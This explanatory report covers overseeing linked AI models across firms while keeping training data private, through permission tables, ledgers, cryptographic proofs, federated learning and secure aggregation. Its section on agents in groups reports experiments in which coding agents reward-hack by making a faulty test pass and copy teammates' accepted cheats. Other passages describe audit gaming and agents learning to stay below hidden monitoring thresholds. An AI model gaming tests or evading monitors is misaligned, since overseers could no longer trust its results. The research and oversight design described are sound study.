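# Overseeing linked AI models across companies while keeping training data confidential

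## The parties, the data and the kinds of access

An AI model is a program built from examples, called training data. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs fit those examples. Companies increasingly build products from other companies' models, so a fault in one firm's model can affect another firm's decisions. Customers, business partners and regulators therefore want to check how these models perform and whether they follow the rules. The firms that built the models want to keep the training data confidential, because it is valuable or because it belongs to someone else.

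Most proposals for overseeing linked models while keeping training data confidential fall into five groups. Companies can keep shared records that only admitted members may read. They can publish cryptographic proofs, which let an outsider confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it. They can run tests inside a sealed part of a processor. They can let outside examiners in under strict conditions. Finally, the law can require them to disclose information. Each approach starts with deciding who can see what, and a single loan application can involve half a dozen organisations that would decide this differently.

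### A bank and its credit model

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank decides on loan applications with a credit model that it rents from a software vendor. The vendor trained the model on confidential repayment records from two credit bureaus, which collect data on who borrowed, how much, and which instalments they missed. The bank also has its own fraud model, which scores how likely each applicant's details are to be false. That score is one of the credit model's inputs.

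A model owner is a company that builds or controls a model and holds its training data. The vendor owns the credit model. The bank is the vendor's customer, but it owns the fraud model. The bureaus are data suppliers. An auditor is an independent party that checks a company's claims against evidence, and a regulator has legal authority over the bank and perhaps over some of the others. An overseer is anyone outside the model owner who checks its model. A partner is a company that contributes data, a model or both to a shared arrangement. The bank would become a partner if it trained its fraud model jointly with other banks.

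Double roles like the bank's are normal. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. An organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that the other's AI work relies on, and the same firm may be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not reach private deals, so the network may well omit a contract between a bank and a credit-model vendor. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes research consortia in which one institution can be collaborator, computer operator, model user and auditor all at once. A permission that is harmless in one of these roles may cause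 harm in another.

The bank wants to know how often the credit model misjudges borrowers like its own, what kind of data went into it, and when the vendor changes it. It wants to keep its customers' applications confidential, along with the workings of its fraud model, since a fraudster who learned which details raise the score could avoid them. The vendor wants to know which loans defaulted and to be warned of any change in the fraud score. It wants to keep its weights, its method and the records it licensed confidential. Each bureau wants assurance that the vendor used its records only as the licence allows. It also wants to keep them from the bank and, above all, from the other bureau, which is a direct competitor.

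The regulator wants to know whether the lending is sound and lawful, and has little to keep secret apart from its confidential files and the tests it plans to run. The auditor needs enough access to support the findings it signs, but it also poses a risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The borrowers in the bureaus' records signed none of these contracts, but a leak would expose them first.

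### How models become linked

In the bank's case, the fraud model's score feeds into the vendor's credit model. Suppose the bank retrains the fraud model, and honest applicants now score 30 out of 100 on average instead of 20. The fraud model may still detect fraud as well as before, because the bank can adjust its own alarm threshold to match. But the vendor tuned the credit model to the old scale, so it starts turning down sound borrowers. The vendor sees more refusals despite no change in its own code, and to the bank the vendor's model appears to be at fault. Neither can trace the cause without information from the other.

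Bank supervisors address this kind of dependence. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes it as sound practice to assess the risk of models in aggregate as well as one by one. Aggregate risk includes interactions among models and their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. Two unconnected models can therefore fail together. For example, another lender's model that learned from the same bureau's faulty records would carry the same error. The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

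A company may also build one model on another, usually by training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Flaws in the original model can carry over to every model built on it. If the vendor had started from a large developer's general-purpose model, the bank would depend on that developer without having a contract with it.

Sometimes the chain forms a loop. The bank reports its borrowers' repayments to the bureaus, the bureaus license the records to the vendor, and the vendor trains the next version on them. Applicants the bank refuses leave no repayment record for that loan, so the data may never show that a refusal was mistaken. Cen and colleagues describe feedback loops as common in the AI supply chain and point out that asking who is upstream no longer makes sense inside one.

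Several organisations can train a model together, usually through federated learning. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data, keeps the raw data where it is, and sends only the resulting changes to the weights to a coordinator, which merges them into one shared model. Swift (2025), the member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported experiments with 13 financial institutions in which a federated model caught known frauds twice as effectively as one trained on a single institution's data. The ten million transactions in the trial were artificial, so the result is a weak guide to real fraud. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

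Finally, companies' agents may interact with each other. An agent, in the current sense, is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The Australian government report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, from a direct message to a shared file. It sorts deployments by the minimum governance that all the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, with each controlling only its own. On the open internet there may be no common authority, and an organisation can do little except verify and contain each interaction.

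This last kind of link is the least established. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that firms rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and that public-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. They did see consumers' own agents starting to use customer services. For the bank, that would mean receiving a loan application from a borrower's software, with nobody to vouch for it.

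### What an overseer may ask for

Requests for "transparency" tend to run together four different things: performance figures, compliance records, the model itself and the training data.

Performance figures are results such as the share of good borrowers whom the credit model rejects, overall or for a particular group. Compliance records document what a company did, and an overseer can read them without access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor of a leading AI developer might request, and much of the list consists of compliance records, including system logs, approval emails, board minutes, earlier compliance reviews and signed statements from management. For the bank's vendor, compliance records would include the bureaus' licences and a log of which data records went into which version of the model.

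Access to the model comes in degrees. With black-box access, an overseer can submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the overseer inspect the weights, architecture and intermediate calculations. Charnock and colleagues distinguish both from information about the model, such as how the developer trained and tested it. The bank, for example, can run the credit model thousands of times a day and still know almost nothing about how the vendor made it.

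Writers use "grey-box" for access between these two, but disagree on what it includes. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it to mean access to logs, prompts and other traces of a model in use, but not to its internals. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant, running on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay its logs but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it can reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

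Sources disagree more seriously about whether white-box access includes the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it. So does the glossary in Brundage and colleagues, but their table of access levels limits white-box access to the model's internals and puts training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box", with documentation and source code. The narrower meaning is more useful when the data is confidential, because a vendor might open its weights to an auditor under supervision and still have no right to show the bureaus' records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that access is partial in practice, and that an investigator may have the weights without the data.

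Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators of the leading AI developers rarely if ever received training data. Similarly, the Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still describes it as sound practice to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance. It recommends monitoring the model's results, but does not explain how a bank can understand data it never receives. No single group has complete information about a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss.

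### Who may do what

Permissioned access means that only identified parties get in, and that each may see or do only what its role allows. It is easiest to picture as a table. For the bank's credit model, the parties might agree on something like this:

| Party | May read | May run | May approve | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own model; both bureaus' records, under licence | Training and tests of the credit model | Release of a new version | Overall performance figures |
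| Each bureau | Its own records; the log of their use | Nothing | Any new use of its records | Nothing |
| Bank | Performance figures; change notices; a summary of the training data | The credit model on its own applicants; its fraud model | Use of a new version in its lending | Its own lending results |
| Auditor | Compliance records; samples of the data, on the vendor's premises | Tests of its own choosing | Its own findings | A summary, after the vendor has checked it for secrets |
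| Regulator | The auditor's full report; the bank's own checks | Tests on request | Remedies for any breach | Its decisions |

The four verbs matter because a party can have one kind of access without another. The bank, for example, runs a model that it may not read, and a bureau can veto a new use of its records but has no say over the model. Charnock and colleagues list some rules from other industries that keep actual access in line with such a table: temporary accounts that disable themselves, access limited to what the role requires, and separation of duties, so that the same person does not both carry out a sensitive step and approve it.

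A table of permissions specifies who may open a file, but not what someone can work out without opening it, so Kotevska and colleagues treat access control and confidentiality separately. They propose that any promise of confidentiality should specify six things: what it protects, from whom, through which channel, what may still be disclosed, what the guarantee is, and what evidence supports it. "The bureaus' records are safe" specifies at most one of these. A fuller version would be that the bank's staff, who see only the credit model's outputs and the performance figures, may learn average error rates but not whether a named person missed a payment. This version would still need a guarantee and supporting evidence, which the table of permissions does not provide.

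### Some technical terms

The tools that might provide these kinds of access come largely from cryptography and computer security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of them.

A ledger is a shared log in which members can add entries but cannot change past ones undetected. Blockchains, the best-known kind, are usually open to everyone, but only approved members can join a permissioned ledger. The bank, the vendor and the bureaus could use one to record each new version of the credit model.

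A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing even one repayment record in the file will, in practice, change the hash. A company can publish the hash of a dataset or model as a commitment to that version, without revealing the contents. If the company later produces an altered version, anyone can see that the hashes don't match. A careful company also mixes a secret random number into the calculation so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing them and comparing hashes. The commitment does not show that the data was accurate in the first place.

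A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The vendor could commit to its weights and then prove that those weights produced the decision on a given application. The bank would check the proof without seeing the weights.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. An auditor could run a test inside one on the vendor's model and the bureaus' records, and only the result would come out. Because the auditor also cannot look inside, the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program it is running. Kotevska and colleagues caution that an attestation is evidence of which code ran, and that someone still has to establish that the code releases only what it should.

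## The case for shared oversight and the case for secrecy

Even if the vendor, the bank and both credit bureaus each test their own systems and find nothing wrong, a fault that arises only when the systems work together can still harm borrowers. For example, the bank's new fraud scores made the vendor's model refuse creditworthy applicants. Advocates of shared oversight point to harms like this one, while defenders of secrecy point to what the companies, and the people in their data, would lose if the records got out. The two camps are often talking about different information, so they disagree less than it first appears.

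### Harms that no single company can see

Pricing software has already produced such a harm. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no channel for communicating with each other. Such software can learn from prices alone that rivals match a cut and often follow a rise. A station owner who inspected the program would have seen it responding sensibly to the market, and only someone comparing stations could have spotted the pattern. The owner was also earning more, so had little reason to look. Reid and colleagues therefore want shared agreements to make monitoring compulsory where companies profit from the fault.

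AI systems can also do damage by reacting to the same signal at once. In October 2025, Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), co-hosted a workshop on this with more than 50 experts. According to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, one concern was that agents managing companies' cash might make deposits less stable by responding faster to rumours or posted interest rates. If many companies move their money to safer banks at the same time, they can cause a bank run, even though each is being prudent.

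The participants also worried about shared suppliers. Most of these suppliers fall outside financial regulation, so nobody can tell clearly how far a failure would spread, yet each bank remains answerable for the services it buys. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates national financial authorities, examined dependence on shared suppliers in its advice on monitoring AI. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, has since urged preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

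There are already documented cases of deliberate misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes covert influence and phishing campaigns whose operators appeared to use several companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds a Chinese influence operator who did the same. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, as telling reporters that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how such people use any one model. In one case, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and it credits Anthropic's detailed public report for the connection. Neither company needed the other's training data for this, only an account of what people had done with the model.

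### What shared oversight would involve

Reid and colleagues ask for similar information in their August 2026 framework for AI agents that work across company boundaries. Each company's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary, so a company can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of. The framework includes three measures directly relevant to this gap for companies that deploy agents under agreed rules.

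The companies first draw a joint map of the data meant to pass between them, and each checks the map against its own legal and contractual duties. In the bank's case, the map would show repayment records going from the bureaus to the vendor, fraud scores from the bank to the vendor, and repayment reports from the bank to the bureaus. It would show the routes and types of data without including any of the records.

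The companies also agree in advance how to respond together if data leaks, and promise to report incidents to one another, since a fault may begin in one company and appear in another. Each company signs the log of its own agents' actions so that they can reconstruct what happened. Reid and colleagues note that a signature commits the company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the events took place.

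Finally, Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents by combining data from all participants and looking for collective patterns, such as prices that move in step or customers' agents that all switch supplier at once. They do not ask companies to open their agents to full inspection by every counterparty. A strong enough signal could trigger an automatic pause in trading. The exact threshold has to stay hidden from participants, or their agents could learn to stay just below it.

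The framework also calls for joint tests in a shared environment. A company without one can build imitations of its partners' agents and test against those, but the tests are only as good as its guesses about how the partners built their agents. Reid and colleagues treat the methods for proper joint tests as an open research problem. The framework is a set of options drawn from published work and industry consultation, and no group of companies has yet shown that the full set works. There is also little sign of demand for the reporting part. When OSFI's workshop asked which actions would most strengthen resilience against supplier risk, 52% of participants chose legislation covering AI suppliers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and 4% chose mandatory incident reporting. Participants could pick only two, so the 4% reflects low priority more than opposition.

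Very little of this requires anyone to hand over training data. The hard case is a common cause in the data itself, such as one bureau's faulty records. Population monitoring could reveal that two lenders' models share an error, but someone would still have to trace it to the records.

### Agents that behave differently in a group

There would be little reason to test agents jointly if they behaved the same in a group as they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether they do, with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and told any agent that could not finish the task to stop and explain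 why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

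Part of the gap between lone agents and teams came from the team's instructions rather than from teammates. Even in the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A later experiment better isolates the group's effect because it changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

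Cheating also spread when it wasn't labelled as approved. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

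Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it. This favours quick incident reports, but a shared record also carries a risk, because any agent able to read an entry documenting a violation for overseers can learn the method from it.

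Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and no real companies were involved. The results therefore show that such contagion can happen, but not how often it happens between businesses. Models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

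Choosing the right model may not be enough to protect a company. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on small, openly available models could induce reward hacking in stronger proprietary ones, so even a partner's weaker agent may cause trouble. As Vaid notes, they also found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that resists in one setting may not resist in another, and testing one company's agent on its own would miss the difference.

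### Why companies keep training data secret

Defenders of secrecy can accept the case for shared oversight and still refuse to open their datasets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) sets out the reasons a model owner may have for refusing. The first is that good datasets are expensive to assemble, especially those that record people's judgements of a model's answers, and a competitor who obtained a copy would get the benefit without the expense. Some companies also hold data that no rival can buy. Meta, for example, has its users' posts on Facebook and Instagram, and would lose an advantage by sharing a dataset built from them. xAI has gone to court over a California law on disclosing training data. Rival drug companies, however, have trained models jointly without showing one another their data.

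Much of the data describes people who never agreed to an inspection. A borrower who let a bureau record her missed payments did not agree to let the bank's auditor read about them, and privacy law may forbid the transfer however careful the auditor is. Contracts impose further duties. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot take data back once it has been shared with another organisation, even if the original consent or confidentiality terms were not passed on with it. The vendor would then be in breach of its licence, and the bureaus could not recover the records.

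Security is another reason for secrecy, because each additional copy of the data gives thieves another target. Some details are dangerous to share even without the data. Bucknall and colleagues note that a description of a model's safeguards can help people get around them. The bank has the same worry about its fraud model.

A company may also want to hide that it is taking part at all. Kotevska and colleagues argue that the secret worth protecting is often an institution's participation, strategy or technical ability, and that partners can infer these from timing and activity logs without seeing any of its records. If the vendor's log showed a sudden burst of work on small-business loans, each bureau would learn that a new product was coming. An audit log that satisfies an overseer can therefore become a leak itself if someone copies it into a general analytics system. The most likely snoop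 is a partner that follows every rule and studies everything it is allowed to see.

Bucknall and colleagues add that a model owner may also keep a dataset closed for less respectable reasons, either to defend itself against copyright claims or to conceal that it mishandled data. Outsiders can seldom check the motive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025)*, which scores large AI developers on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. Training data remains among the most opaque areas. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, lists copyright, licences and personal information among the topics on which companies have tended to score poorly.

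Those are the topics on which disclosure could create legal trouble, but a company may also owe somebody else confidentiality on them, so its motive can't be inferred from silence alone. A better test is how the company responds to an offer of confidential examination. Fear of rivals is a good reason not to publish records, but a much weaker reason to refuse an examiner who is bound to secrecy and works on the company's premises. If licences or privacy law rule out even that, the company should be able to identify the relevant clause.

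### Overseers have secrets too

A test loses its value if the company knows the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the engine ran during it. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

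Knowing only how a model will be scored can let a vendor game the audit. If the vendor learned that its auditor would measure only the share of eventual defaulters the model catches, it could raise that share by refusing more applicants, including sound borrowers. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, feared such a leak, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private ones. In *UK AISI's Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's state AI testing institute also asks for guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and wants to cooperate with them without revealing its full method.

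Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in set notation. The model owner, M, and the overseer, E (for evaluator), each have a private set, P_M or P_E, of information they hold and want to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, of what they need from the other for the evaluation. There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the overseer needs something the owner wants to hide, or if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty, meaning the reverse. If both intersections are non-empty, the privacy problem is mutual.

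The paper's verbal explanation of P_M ∩ R_E swaps the two parties. It describes a model owner who wants to know something the evaluator would keep private, which is P_E ∩ R_M. The formula is right, and so is the definition of a mutual problem, which requires both overlaps.

For the vendor and its auditor, the four sets might look like this:

| | Vendor (M) | Auditor (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Private set, P | The bureaus' records; the credit model's weights; the training method | The invented loan applications used as tests; the scoring method |
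| Required set, R | Assurance that the auditor runs only the agreed tests and stores results securely | The records, or reliable facts about them; proof of which model version is under test |

The auditor's need for the records conflicts directly with the vendor's duty to protect them. There is a less obvious conflict in the other direction. The vendor wants assurance about the auditor's conduct, which Bucknall and colleagues count as a kind of information. The easiest way to get it is to watch every query, but that exposes the tests, even though the vendor has no use for the invented applications themselves.

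Stating the need more narrowly may shrink either overlap. To prove that the tested version is the one customers use, the vendor could give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. An auditor who asks whether a particular person's record was in the training data needs only a yes or a no. But an auditor looking for errors nobody has anticipated can't ask such a specific question, and will probably need to explore the records. The notation doesn't capture this difference because it shows only whether an overlap exists.

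In an ordinary test, either the company gives the overseer its model or the overseer gives the company its questions. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, explains this in *OpenMined's PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes a test that hid both. Bucknall and colleagues find that the overseer usually takes the risk, because it sends its questions to the company's own servers and has to trust a promise not to keep them. These tests have mostly been voluntary, so a company that dislikes the overseer's terms can decline. A badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and expose the models instead.

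Some people would prefer overseers to show companies their methods. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic commented that it could have helped the testers find more had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the owner often knows best how to test its model, but would have the owner share more of that knowledge while the overseer keeps its methods private. Overseers would then sometimes rediscover things the company already knew, but that seems worth accepting to get a result the company could not prepare for.

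In the bank's case, the most sensitive items in the vendor's private set belong to the bureaus, so the vendor and the auditor cannot settle the terms between themselves. Both bureaus must also agree, and a two-party definition leaves out that requirement.

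## Sharing records among partners through permissioned ledgers

The vendor, the bank and the two bureaus could leave every repayment record where it is and share only facts about the records: which dataset trained which version of the credit model, under whose licence, and how that version performed in tests. A permissioned ledger is the usual place to keep such facts. Owkin, an AI company that builds software for joint training, argued in *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) that competitors can work together without having to trust one another if every action leaves a permanent trace.

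Ledger software handles storage and access rules well. It is much weaker at making sure that the entries are true.

### How an entry reaches the ledger

Suppose the vendor wants to register version 4 of the credit model. Its software connects to the ledger and presents a digital certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to a named organisation. The other members approved this certificate when the vendor joined.

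The ledger's software then checks what the vendor's role allows. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's open-source ledger software, CCF, does this. Each operation has a rule about who may call it, and CCF rejects calls from anyone else before the operation starts. For example, the vendor could register a new version of the credit model, but a bureau could not. In the paper's example, a group of banks shares a service that lets only the regulator retrieve the names of people whose total funds exceed some threshold.

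The vendor's entry, signed with its key, contains a hash of the model file, a hash of the training dataset and the reference numbers of the two bureaus' licences. The auditor then tests version 4 on past loans and adds an entry stating that the model would have refused 6% of the borrowers who repaid. The auditor includes a cryptographic commitment to the test set, so it can later prove which test data it used without showing the data to the vendor. When the bank approves version 4 for its own lending, it signs an entry too.

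Months later, the regulator may ask whether version 4 had passed its test before the bank started using it. The bank can answer with receipts from CCF. CCF hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root, which the service signs at intervals. A receipt contains the signed root and the hashes needed to recompute it from one entry, about 20 for a ledger with a million entries. The regulator can check the receipt offline, without joining the ledger or seeing any other entry. Each receipt also shows its entry's position in the ledger, so two receipts can show that the test came before the approval.

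The repayment records, the weights and the test questions all stay off the ledger. Somy, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Ownership preserving AI Market Places using Blockchain*, made the same choice for their training-data marketplace, so their entries could be short and companies could keep using their existing storage. But a hash is only useful while somebody still has the file. If the vendor deletes the training data, an auditor has nothing to compare with the hash.

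### Linking models to licences

When a fault spreads, an overseer also needs to know which models share a source, so registering each version separately would not help much. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBis, a prototype built to track copyright licences, which records these connections in three linked lists, one each for datasets, licences and models. Each model's record lists the datasets that trained it and any earlier model it came from.

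Before training, the model owner looks up the licence for each dataset. A smart contract, a program that the ledger runs under rules agreed in advance, checks whether the licence is still valid, for instance whether it has expired or excludes the country where the model owner operates. If there is no valid licence, the model owner requests one from the copyright owner, who drafts and signs it. The licence takes effect on the ledger only when the model owner accepts it. A renewal adds a new licence and leaves the old one in place, so either side can later prove what the terms were.

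If a bureau found that a year of its repayment records was wrong, the vendor could follow the links from that dataset to every version of the credit model trained on it, and to any versions fine-tuned from those. In the prototype's tests, finding all the models that depended on one licence took about 1.5 seconds.

Only the vendor could run that search, though. In IBis, both parties sign a licence and can read it, but only the model owner signs and can read the records of datasets and models. A bureau could therefore confirm the terms of its licence but not see whether the vendor had used its records in a second product. IBis can notify a copyright owner about a new model if the licence requires it, but only if the vendor has registered the model honestly. A consortium that wanted more oversight could let each bureau read and countersign any dataset record that mentions its data.

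### Keeping entries from other members

The vendor's licence with one bureau includes a price that the other bureau would want to know. Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned ledgers, lets members who want privacy from the rest form a channel with its own ledger. Sai and colleagues point out that a program on a channel can limit who may query an entry, but every member of the channel receives a copy of the channel's whole ledger. The vendor could set up a separate channel with each bureau, but then neither ledger would contain the full list of licences behind version 4.

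Sai and colleagues chose a different ledger system, Canton, for this reason. On Canton, a member's computer receives only the records to which that member is a party. Each bureau would receive its own licence but none of its rival's records.

CCF instead runs the ledger inside trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of processors. The software encrypts private entries before they leave the sealed area and writes public ones in plain text, so the computers' operators can store the complete ledger without being able to read the private entries. The program inside can still work with all the private entries together, which is hard to do with separate channels. For example, it could show the bank that both bureaus' licences for version 4 are valid without revealing the terms of either.

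This design requires members to trust more things. Howard and colleagues assume that the hardware and its manufacturer are trustworthy, that the program contains no errors, and that the operators will not deliberately take the service down. If most of the computers fail at once, the members can restore the ledger from a single surviving copy, but the latest entries may be missing. The restored service has a new cryptographic identity, so members can at least tell that a break occurred.

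Members also have to agree on who can change the rules. A CCF service has a "constitution", a short program that decides which proposals pass. By default, a proposal needs votes from more than half of the members, and CCF publishes the signed votes in plain text so anyone can audit them. A majority vote is risky for the bureaus. If the five members were the vendor, the bank, the auditor and the two bureaus, the first three could approve a new program that let them read the bureaus' private entries. The constitution can give chosen members a veto, and both bureaus would need one to prevent this.

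A similar choice applies to the key that unlocks the private entries after a breakdown. CCF splits the key into shares, gives one each to some or all of the members, and sets a threshold for how many shares are needed to rebuild it. A group with fewer shares learns nothing about the key. With five members and a threshold of three, the same three could pool their shares, so the bureaus should insist on four.

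### Ten drug companies and one shared model

The MELLODDY project (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery) tested many of these ideas on real trade secrets from June 2019 to May 2022. Ten competing drug companies took part: Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) also lists seven technical partners, including Owkin itself, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Belgian university KU Leuven. According to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, the budget was about €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million, and nearly all the rest was public money.

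Drug companies run laboratory tests, called assays, to find out what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or poisons liver cells. A model trained on past assays can predict the results for new molecules, which helps chemists decide what to make next. Each company had decades of results and treated them as trade secrets, since patents did not yet protect most of them. The project's paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules in the combined data.

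A rival could work out what a company was working on from just a list of its assays. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain how the project dealt with this by splitting the model in two. All ten companies together trained the lower part, the trunk, which turned a description of a molecule's structure into numbers useful for many different predictions. The upper part, the head, turned those numbers into predictions for one company's own assays, and each company trained its head alone, without sharing it. Banks could divide a fraud model the same way, with a shared trunk that learned general signs of fraud and a private head for each bank's own products.

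Each company prepared its data on its own premises, using shared software and a manual that all of them had approved. It removed the original chemical structures and assay names, then loaded the rest into its own account on Amazon's cloud. Assays appeared on the platform only as column numbers, and only the company that owned an assay had the file matching its number to the assay. Every training or testing task ran inside the account of the company whose data it used, so each company kept control of its data even though the data was stored off its premises.

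The platform's permissions came down to the following:

| Item | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Measurements and molecule descriptions | The company that owned them |
| Full model, including the private head | The company that trained it |
| One company's update to the trunk | That company; the central server received only a masked version |
| Combined update to the trunk | All ten companies, but not the central server |
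| Training code and definitions of the test scores | All partners |
| Test scores | All partners, without the company's name |

The anonymous scores let a company compare its model with the others without learning which rival had the weakest one. That was enough for ten competitors who only wanted better models, but not for a bank that needs to know whether its vendor's model is the weak one. Partners who depend on one another's models would have to agree to be named alongside their scores.

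Owkin managed the central account that combined the updates. The software firm Kubermatic ran a second central account for code versions, security keys and cost reports. Each drug company administered its own account, which only its designated contact could access. When something broke, specialists from other organisations, who had no access to the system, had to talk the contact through the repair. A mistake at one company could create work for all the others.

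An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform against standards for technical and data security, but did not assess the quality of the measurements. The drug companies' own security experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change for security problems before it went live, which extended the checks to changes made after the audit.

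### Adding up updates without seeing them

Someone who saw a single company's update to the trunk could often tell whether a given molecule was in that company's data. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, which reveals the sum of the updates but not the individual updates.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, want to change one weight by 5, −2 and 4. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the pair adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If A and B choose 10, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 7, the companies send the following numbers:

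| Company | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 | +3 | | 18 |
| B | −2 | −10 | | +7 | −5 |
| C | 4 | | −3 | −7 | −6 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The server receives 18, −5 and −6, from which it can work out only the sum of the true updates. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the sum is still 7.

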